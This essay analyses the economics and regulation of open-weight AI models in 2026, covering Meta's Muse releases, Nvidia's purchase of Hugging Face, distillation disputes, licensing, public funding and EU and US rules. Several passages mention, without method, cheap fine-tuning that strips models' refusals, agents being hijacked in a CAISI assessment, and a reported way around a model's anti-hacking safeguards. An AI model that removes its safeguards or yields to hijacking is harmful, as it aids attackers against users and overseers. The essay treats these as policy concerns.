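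One founder's move doesn't show how common this is. A company can also hire another company's staff without buying it. In 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, another chip designer, and hired its engineers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Groq was not an open AI project, but a closed developer could make the same kind of deal with one, and the project would then exist in name but without the people who made it worth supporting.

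### Meta's retreat and return

For several years Meta was the most important American sponsor of open weights. It launched the Llama models in February 2023. Llama gave the company influence over what other developers built, although competitors earned more by selling access to closed models, as Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, explains. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark and kept its weights private. By August it had changed course again:

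| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Weights available under Meta's licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights | Weights available under the Apache 2.0 software licence |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights | Weights available under Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that its new research division was running. "Resume" implies that there had been a break. Meta had decided to sell something else for a while; no rival had bought its open models or hired away its whole team.

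Model weights can't be recalled once released, which worries advocates of testing but protected developers who had built on Llama. But an old copy doesn't improve, and within a year or so it will be well behind newer models. When a sponsor withdraws, developers lose the next model, and most small companies can't afford to train a replacement.

Muse Glimmer filled only part of the gap. It is small enough to run on a home computer with a single graphics card, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). Meta trained it by distillation from the closed Muse Spark, so the public received a reduced copy of the company's better model. On the same day, Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and it released the weights of Muse Spark Open a little over nine weeks later.

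Zuckerberg argued in an essay published with Muse Glimmer that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan suggests that Meta also had a more commercial reason, since its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's and it wanted to regain momentum. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) takes a similar view. Both motives may be genuine. If Meta publishes on principle, it should continue when it catches up, but catching up would give it a reason to stop if it publishes to make up for being behind.

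Zuckerberg said that under Meta's new rules, its independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. That could prevent a reckless release, but it would not oblige Meta to release any models.

When one sponsor pulls back, another company can take its place. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and by early December Amazon's Ergo held that position in Raschka's comparison. The public depends less on any one sponsor when several have reasons to publish, though a change in the market could remove those reasons for all of them at once.

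### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the central model hub, for $12.93 billion. In early December the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders. Up to $1 billion more would go to employees in shares to persuade them to stay, which suggests that Nvidia thinks part of the company's value depends on keeping them.

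Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company approached Nvidia during the summer because it needed more resources, scale and visibility (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*). The $12.93 billion price was about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*), which implies revenue of about $150 million a year for a site with more than 18 million users. An S&P Global analyst also thought Hugging Face probably needed "deeper pockets" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*).

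A year earlier, Delangue had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion, according to Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*. He had also called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. His change of mind shows that the head of a successful open platform could sincerely worry about this danger and still decide that the platform was better off inside the world's most valuable company.

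Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole AI industry and support open models from every developer. Users would choose their own software, cloud services and chips, and would not have to use Nvidia's. EconoTimes adds that the site would operate independently and not favor Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. In the announcement, Nvidia did not say how long these promises would last or name anyone outside the company who could enforce them.

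Nvidia could benefit a good deal without breaking them. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia buys Hugging Face for 13B* argues that Hugging Face is valuable because everyone uses it, so closing the site to others would destroy what Nvidia had paid for. Nvidia needs only to make the site work exceptionally well with its own chips. A programmer might find a model there, test it, adapt it to Nvidia's chips and start using it with a few clicks, while the same work on another company's chips took an afternoon. The site would still allow other chips, but developers might design their models for Nvidia's hardware from the start, a possibility that Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) also raises.

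Rivals might leave Hugging Face before anything like that happened. Chip designers use the site to test and distribute their work, and The Indian Express expects them to be less willing to rely on it if a competitor owns it. The newspaper compares this to OpenAI withdrawing its models from Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor. If other chip makers put less effort into Hugging Face, models there would gradually come to work best on Nvidia's chips, even if Nvidia kept its promises.

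The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two people cited in an article carried by NDTV. Officials have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Specialists worried about their access to that software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. The questions are part of a long investigation of Nvidia's business and are not evidence that it has done anything wrong.

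Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, and says nobody has contributed more, so the purchase should not be described as absorption by a closed rival. Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026) cites a count by the investment firm Galaxy that puts Nvidia's commitment to open models at $26 billion over five years. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because customers such as Google and OpenAI are designing their own chips, and it gains if many other companies and governments train and run models on the chips it sells. It also backs OpenAI and Anthropic, and sells chips to both closed and open developers.

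The purchase is still absorption in the sense of ownership, and it brings two dangers that have little to do with closed models. One is the bias towards Nvidia's hardware, and the other is that much of open AI would depend on one company's decisions. The second danger became clear when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Lambert wrote that Huang's departure would be "very bad" for open models in the United States, as Infobae reports, although someone at Nvidia expected no effect on its Nemotron models. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November and he returned to work on 1 December. Delangue said that the changes had not derailed the purchase.

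Nvidia's commercial reason for supporting open models would probably have outlasted Huang, since it comes from selling chips. A government could cause more serious trouble. Nvidia warned investors that official restrictions might harm Hugging Face as well as its own business, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Many of the best models on the site are Chinese, and Nvidia may find it harder to resist pressure to remove those models because it needs Washington's permission to sell its best chips in China.

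Users could upload their models to another hub, but it would be harder to change the habits of 18 million people and replace the links, discussions and software that depend on models being on Hugging Face. The bigger the hub, the more Nvidia could favour its own products before anyone found it worthwhile to leave.

### Knowledge also flows from closed models to open ones

Open-weight models' average lag behind closed models, as measured by Epoch AI, has grown by only about a month so far. If richer companies were drawing people and ideas away from open projects, one would expect the lag to grow steadily.

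This is good evidence that open models as a whole are not dying out. It is weaker evidence about particular projects, because the lag depends only on the best open-weight model at each moment. Every American non-profit laboratory could shut down while Moonshot kept the lag short. American companies would also struggle to buy a leading Chinese developer, so the strongest open projects may be the ones the richest closed companies are least able to absorb.

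Distillation, or training on another model's answers, may partly explain why the lag is short. If open groups in the earlier example could recover half of the closed firm's 60 units this way, they would have 70 units instead of 40, compared with the firm's 100. They would copy some of what the firm's model can do without necessarily learning how the firm trained it. A closed company that reads open research usually learns the method as well.

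In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese developers that publish open-weight models, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total.

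Anthropic made the accusation against its own competitors and published totals, not records that outsiders could check. Even if every figure is right, we can't work out from a count of exchanges how much the models improved. A few hundred thousand well-chosen answers might improve a model more than ten million routine ones. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, but it is equally hard to say how good that model would have been without distillation.

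In Anthropic's statement that month, Amodei said distillation matters because it takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers do better than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the best American models, but not let them catch up.

The July letter in support of open weights defends ordinary distillation but describes "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a legitimate concern for targeted legal and commercial rules. Amodei accepts this distinction, which the dispute often blurs. OpenAI signed the letter, although Ars Technica reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

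The letter does not say where lawful distillation ends. Some cases are easy. Meta owned both models when it distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, so nobody else had grounds to complain. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names to get around a ban is deceiving the company that runs the service. It is harder to judge an ordinary paying customer who uses a closed model's answers to train a competing one, against the terms of service. That may be a breach of contract, but it isn't obvious that it should be an offence, or that a government should punish people who later download the resulting weights. Closed developers also trained their models on a great deal of writing without the writers' consent, so it is awkward for them to call learning from another's output theft.

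How the dispute ends will affect the balance between open and closed models. If distillation contributes as much as Amodei believes, effective measures against it should lengthen open models' lag. If the lag stays at a few months after closed developers have cut off most of the suspicious accounts, open developers' own research probably contributed more than distillation.

### Openness as a strategy of large companies

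David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024) that openness does not by itself spread power more widely. They reject the picture of small open projects struggling against large closed companies, because making a leading model still takes huge amounts of computing power, data and labour, and a few companies control most of those. The same companies can use talk of openness to win favourable rules.

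On this view, a large company can profit from an open project without buying it or hiring its staff. Meta created PyTorch, a free set of tools that many researchers use to build models. When outsiders build on PyTorch, their work fits easily into Meta's own systems, and Meta can benefit from improvements it didn't pay for. Llama brought Meta influence in much the same way. Nvidia's support for open models brings it customers for its chips.

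Meta, for example, offered the weights of Muse Spark Open through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Hugging Face. A company that adopts the model to stop depending on one large supplier may well end up paying another for the computing power to run it. As an alternative, Meta suggests two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which a small business could afford but most households could not.

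Widder and colleagues are right that a release can enrich a large company and still count as open, but such a release can also help the model's users. A hospital that rents computers from Amazon to run an open model can move the same model to another host if Amazon raises its price. Open weights can thus reduce a company's power over a model's users while doing little to reduce its power over who can afford to train the next one.

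## What can keep open projects independent?

To stay independent, an open project needs to stop richer companies from using its work and giving nothing back, pay for its next model, keep its staff, and keep control of its own decisions. Most proposals help with one of these needs and do little for the others.

### Licences that oblige users to share

In software, the traditional defence against one-sided use is copyleft. The best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who passes on a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. A company therefore can't sell an improved version and keep its source code secret.

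That duty applies only when somebody passes on a copy. A company that changes a program, runs it on its own servers and sells access over the internet does not have that duty. A stricter licence, the Affero GPL, extends it to programs that people use over a network.

Copyleft licences are poorly suited to model weights. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and runs it on servers for its customers without distributing the weights, so an ordinary copyleft licence would not have made Cursor publish anything. An Affero-style licence might have, but Moonshot would have had to persuade a court that copyright protects weights and that Cursor's retrained weights were a modified copy of its own.

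It is also unclear what Cursor would have had to share. The new weights would let others run the improved model but wouldn't show how Cursor had improved it. Others would need the training data to learn that, and the data might include customers' private code.

Copyright protects a particular text or program, not the ideas in it, and a project's ideas may be worth more to a rich company than its weights. If a closed company reads an open project's paper and trains its own model by the same method, no copyleft licence applies.

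### Licences that treat large companies differently

Other licences let nearly everyone use a model for free but set special conditions for the biggest users. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro to negotiate an agreement if they exceed a threshold of $20 million a year.

The model in the earlier example cost $100 million to train, and competing hosts sell it for $1.05 per million tokens. If the licence makes every host pay the developer 20 cents for each unit of a million tokens, the price rises to about $1.25. The developer then recovers its costs once the hosts together have sold 500 million units, instead of having to sell 2 billion itself.

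Customers will pay the extra 20 cents only if they can't get an equally good model without the fee, and they often can. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the free-market Manhattan Institute, reports that among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of the Chinese ones carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29 per cent of the American ones.

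GLM-5.3 has a threshold too, but its licence asks for a security review instead of money. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days earlier than it had promised. The Italian company noze, in *GLM-5.3*, describes a text that follows the MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if both of these are true:

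- It gives other people access to the model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them control such things as the inputs or the training data.
- The company and its affiliates together took in more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

The consultancy IntuitionLabs reads the clause the same way. A supermarket chain with sales of $50 billion could build GLM-5.3 into its customer-service chatbot without a review, because the licence exempts products that use the model for particular features. The licence also exempts companies that only pass requests on to another host. The clause is aimed at giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

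The clause is a weak defence against one-sided use, since a cloud company that passes the review need not pay Z.ai or publish anything. But Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, which gives it some bargaining power over much larger companies. The review could also reduce misuse if it made those companies watch their customers more closely, though it would not affect smaller hosts or criminals who run their own copies. Z.ai also released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which can build exploits, under the plain MIT licence.

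Terms like these do not count as open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids licences from discriminating against particular people, groups or uses. Copyleft meets the definition because it gives everyone the same duties, but Moonshot's and Z.ai's thresholds do not. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists the licence as "other". The model is still open-weight, and the difference hardly matters for most companies.

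### What happened when database companies tried this

Several database companies had the same trouble: cloud providers sold their free programs as paid services. In October 2018 MongoDB adopted a licence requiring anyone who sells its database as a service to publish the code of everything used to run that service, including backup tools. The Open Source Initiative does not accept this licence as open source. In January 2019 Amazon launched its own database, which worked with programs written for MongoDB.

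Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, restricted its licence in 2021. Amazon then developed the last version under the old licence into OpenSearch. When Redis also restricted its licence in 2024, programmers from Amazon, Google and other companies continued the old version as Valkey, under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Elastic and Redis have since added the Affero GPL as a licence option, which makes their programs open source again.

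The new licences stopped cloud providers from freely selling the latest versions, but the providers were rich enough to carry on without them. Carrying on with an old model is harder, because although Amazon could retrain old weights, it would eventually have to pay for a new model. Restricting new weights should therefore be more effective than restricting new database code. However, a company can often switch open-weight models fairly quickly, whereas moving years of records to a new database can take months, so developers of open models may lose customers sooner than database developers if they tighten their terms.

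No licence can stop a closed company from hiring the people who trained a model, and even a profitable licence brings in money only after the project has paid for training. Most open projects therefore need a sponsor.

### What each sponsor could withdraw

| Sponsor | Why it pays | What it could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | People who run open models need chips | Money, chips and engineers' time |
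| Hosting company | Customers rent its computers to run the models | Free computing and a place in its catalogue |
| Government that lends computers | Research, and less dependence on foreign companies | The next allocation of computing time |
| Government that buys services | A system it can inspect and run itself | The contract, when it comes up for renewal |
| Charitable donor | Public benefit | The next grant |

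Any of these withdrawals could stop a project from building its next model if it had no other source of money. Projects are safer with several sponsors who fund them for different reasons. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised a combined $152 million, about half each, to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that publishes fully open models. Nvidia might end its support if demand for chips fell, and the government might if its budget were cut, but either could happen without the other.

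Non-profit foundations help most with governance. A foundation can own a project's name, website and code, so that no single company can sell the project or change its licence. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022. Hugging Face, by contrast, has shareholders, who could agree to sell it to Nvidia.

But foundations seldom have enough money to train a leading model. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and intended to share its research. In 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors, because it expected to need far more than donors would give. Its non-profit status did not stop it from keeping the weights of its main language models private from 2020. Foundations also struggle to compete for staff. Few could match the $1 billion in shares that Nvidia has set aside for Hugging Face's employees.

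### Public computing and public orders

Governments can support training directly by lending computers. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the first Apertus models on Alps, a public supercomputer. Governments can also support open developers by becoming their customers, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends for the European Union.

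Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and the centre wants some of that money to go to European developers of open-weight models. Most of it pays for things like roads and medicines, but even 0.1 per cent would be €2 billion. The developers could then live on sales, without direct subsidies. The centre also suggests giving open projects preferential access to the EU's AI Factories, which provide public computing power. The two measures would work well together, because developers could use the computing power to build a model, and customers usually pay only once it exists.

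The centre does not want to force public bodies to buy open models, because it expects closed models to remain better for many tasks and thinks worse public services would discredit the whole policy. It would concentrate on areas where control matters most, such as cybersecurity and health care. Buyers could insist on being able to switch away from proprietary systems. When suppliers are equally capable, buyers could also prefer one that has published safety test results over one that has not.

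Orders would make European developers less dependent on any one sponsor, but they would not stop American companies from hiring their staff. The centre notes that Europe already loses its best researchers to the United States, which has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while Europe has 5 to 6 per cent.

### Paying for models that pass a test

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open developers say they struggle to raise money because investors doubt that free weights will earn much. He proposes an advance market commitment, in which the US government would set criteria for performance and safety and promise a fixed sum to American developers whose open-weight models meet them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the developers. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions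 of dollars.

The promised payment has to cover the risk of failure. If a model costs $100 million to train and has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the criteria, a promise of $110 million is worth only $88 million on average. The government would have to offer more than $125 million, unless the developer also expected to earn money from sales. The developer would also have to borrow the $100 million until the government paid, which is easier for Meta than for a small non-profit.

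Hedlin also suggests that closed companies should sell open developers the right to distil closed models. This would give open developers a lawful and probably cheap way to improve, but would leave them dependent on rivals that could refuse to renew the agreement.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

A Manhattan Institute proposal from October 2026 would have closed companies release open models in exchange for legal protection. Cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law, so the leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbor that would let them work together against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies. Under the proposal, companies that used the safe harbor would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

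A predictable release schedule would help a hospital or startup decide which models to build on. American open releases have so far been voluntary and irregular. Meta, for example, retreated from them and then returned.

Companies would accept the bargain only if the protection were worth more to them than the sales they would lose. Some of the cooperation they want may already be legal. Cybersecurity Dive describes a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust concerns, though Congress had extended it only to the end of September 2026. Companies would give up less for a new protection if such laws already allowed more of the cooperation they want.

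The bargain would also need a rule for models that fail the evaluation. A company that kept its protection without releasing anything would have a reason to want its models to fail, but one that lost its protection would have a reason to press the evaluators to pass them.

Independent open projects would get no money from this arrangement, and they might lose customers to free models from much richer companies. The proposal would ensure that the public has open models, but the large closed companies might be the only ones left making them.

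### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in Congress, would support American open models more directly. Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, introduced it on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). It passed a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 1 September, as his office announced in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

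The bill would direct the Department of Commerce to find out what prevents people from adopting American open models, work with the companies that make them and develop policies to help. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and help with biological weapons, and publish how they compare with American models on cost and performance. Evans's office mentions no money for training and no safety test for the American models that the department would promote. The bill might bring open developers more customers, but it would do little about the other two needs.

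The bill is unlikely to become law soon. PolicySoup lists it as still in committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a new version would need their support. Other AI bills have also moved slowly. Eleven that the House Science Committee approved in July had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

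### The conflict with limiting misuse

Anything that makes open models stronger also helps people who misuse them. If defenders again repair half of the remaining flaws every four months, using public money to shorten open models' lag in hacking ability from six months to three would raise the share of flaws left for attackers from 35 to 59 per cent.

Funders can reduce this conflict by paying only for models that pass a safety test. Few private sponsors have much reason to require one. A chip maker, for example, earns money when people run a model, whether or not releasing it was wise. A government can withhold payment until independent testers have fine-tuned the model as an attacker would and found that it stays below a fixed danger limit. The payment can also give developers a reason to build safeguards they would otherwise leave to others.

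Conditions on public funding do not bind developers that can do without the money. Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta could still publish whatever they liked. Public funding can therefore make the models it pays for safer, but it can't guarantee that every strong open-weight model is safe.

The Manhattan Institute also acknowledges that an American release has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the intellectual property of existing companies. It argues that a narrow range of models would meet all three conditions.

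The institute may be right about biology, because developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data and still produce a good general model. For hacking, the range may be empty. A model that programs better than GLM-5.3 will probably be at least as easy to turn into a hacking tool, so a strict limit would exclude it. A lenient test could allow it because GLM-5.3 is already public, but applying that reasoning to each release would let the risk grow.

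Public money can also buy protection for honest users, who keep a model's safeguards in place. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 assessment by CAISI in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. An open model can evidently resist hijacking well, and a government could require this of the models it buys. Hedlin would also share new safeguards with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing them would make sense even for a government that wanted its own companies to win, because an attacker can use a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

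The value of all these conditions depends on who judges the tests. The Manhattan Institute, Hedlin and Evans all want American open models to catch up with Chinese ones. A government that shares this aim will be tempted to pass a model that is strong but risky. Evans's bill would have the Department of Commerce promote American open models, and the same department includes CAISI, which tests models for danger.

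## Can laws reach a model that anyone can copy?

Developers that don't need public money, such as Moonshot, have to follow a government's rules only if a law obliges them to. No one can enforce a law against a file, so the government has to find a person, a company or a data centre that it can inspect or punish. There are five places to look:

| Where the law acts | Who can be found | What the law can require | What escapes |
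|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training | Chip makers and owners of large data centres | Licences to sell chips or rent them out | Smuggled chips, distillation, small training runs |
| The decision to publish | About ten leading developers | Tests, documents, delay | Developers abroad and models already public |
| Hubs and hosting companies | Hugging Face, cloud companies | Removal of files, checks on customers | Saved copies and private machines |
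| Modification | Companies that sell modified models | Documents, responsibility for the changes | Anonymous accounts |
| Use | Companies, public bodies, criminals who get caught | Penalties, bans on particular tools | Criminals nobody identifies |

### Chips and large training runs

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them, by renting computers in other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule restricting this, which the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia or some twenty other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

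Limits on chips can delay the next leading model, but they can't stop people from removing the safeguards of an existing one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need just over two years for such a run. But O'Brien's team needed only 34 chip-hours to retrain a filtered model, which 750 chips could in principle do in under three minutes.

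A developer may also have bought enough chips already, or obtained them illegally. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. And chip controls slow both careful and careless developers, whether or not they publish their weights.

### What the European Union requires before publication

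The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, uploading a model to a public hub counts as offering it, and the developer is responsible for it rather than the hub. The developer normally has to do four things:

1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
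3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation for authorities or for other companies, and foreign developers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. All of them still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

The Act defines open source differently from the Open Source Initiative. A developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, but doesn't have to describe the training data in detail beyond the summary. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The guidelines exclude licences that set limits based on the number of users or require separate terms for some commercial uses. GLM-5.2, which has the MIT licence, should therefore qualify for the exemption, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's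 Muse Spark Open probably don't.

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. That threshold is half the estimated number of operations in the largest Chinese training runs. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. Besides the four ordinary duties, the developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protection against theft does little once the weights are public.

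Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all these rules. It can demand information, test models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is more than a third of Z.ai's revenue in 2024. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the order wouldn't reach copies people had already saved. The Act therefore has to prevent harm from an open-weight model before release, when it relies on the developer's own tests. The developer must tell the Commission that its model is above the threshold but doesn't need permission to publish it. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act accepts that developers can hardly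 monitor open models after release, and has them focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

A foreign developer with no business in Europe might ignore a fine. If the developer excludes the EU clearly enough, responsibility under the guidelines passes to any company that builds the model into a product for the European market. This gives the Commission a company to deal with, but only if one is selling such a product.

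### When a modifier becomes responsible

Under the guidelines, a person or company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. These duties cover only the changes.

For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 6.7 × 10²⁴. At the speed assumed above, that would take 4.6 million chip-hours and cost about $18.5 million at $4 an hour. At the same hourly price, retraining the much smaller model in O'Brien's experiment cost $136. The Commission's rule rightly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it also exempts nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals.

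A lower threshold would not solve this, because useful adaptations and harmful ones can need the same amount of computing. Lawmakers could instead ban people from deliberately removing safeguards. They would have to make exceptions for researchers who test models this way, and then find the people behind more than a thousand accounts.

### Hubs, hosting companies and users

Hosting companies are easier to find. A government could require them to check who their customers are and to watch for attacks. This should work best for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. An attacker could still choose a host in a country without such a rule or use his own machines. Requiring hubs to remove dangerous files would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

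Laws against fraud and hacking apply whatever tool a criminal uses, so they apply however a model was released. But enforcing them requires catching the criminal, who may live in a country that won't extradite him.

A law can also forbid possession of the model itself. In 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess an AI model designed to generate sexual images of children. Police could then act against someone who had such a model even without finding any images. This approach suits models with hardly any legitimate use, but not a strong programming model, which thousands of honest people need for their work.

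Governments can also control which AI products their own staff use. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Such an order may protect the agencies' data, but it doesn't stop criminals from using DeepSeek.

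### American advice and American tests

In October 2023, a White House order asked for evidence on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, published the resulting report in July 2024. The agency found that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but it did not rule out future ones. It advised the government to gather evidence on what open-weight models could do, compare it with agreed signs of danger and be ready to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

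In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models. It gives the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August officials described the tests to AI companies at a closed meeting. People familiar with the plan told reporters that it covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. The Straits Times reports that the plan excluded Chinese open-weight models, and Xinhua reports that it excluded American ones too, although an open-weight model might face review later if its abilities jumped. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption.

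These outlets agree, which makes the exclusion fairly credible, but they all rely on unnamed sources. The White House did not intend to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check its wording. UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that officials had shown the rules only to a few companies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible framework by arguing that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

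The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models, because CAISI tests them anyway, sometimes before the weights come out. It matters more for American models. Under the reported framework, the government gives up the chance to ask Amazon for access to the next Ergo while Amazon can still keep the weights private.

A compulsory American licence for publishing weights would also face a legal difficulty, because the constitution protects speech and weights may count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether they do, but thinks any licensing system should include protections for speech either way.

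### The letter of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Three days later, ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a possible way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

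Around the same time Z.ai published GLM-5.2, with free use for almost any purpose. Accounts of the timing differ slightly, but the main dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The letter arrives, and Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Mid-June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | A second letter makes an exception for "certain trusted partners" |
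| 30 June | The Commerce Department ends the order |
| 1 July | Customers get Fable 5 back, with extra safeguards |

Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the end of the restriction to 30 June, while National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* gives 1 July for Fable's return. Both can be right, since the decision could come on 30 June and service resume the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, but the evidence doesn't give an exact day. Z.ai must have trained the model before the letter went out, so its release can't have been a hurried response to the letter.

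The episode showed that the government could make a closed American model unavailable worldwide in an evening by sending a letter. It could not do the same to GLM-5.2, an open model, because no single company handled every user's request. Foreign customers also saw that they could lose an American service without warning. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if America could cut off access from one day to the next, its own AI companies would suffer too.

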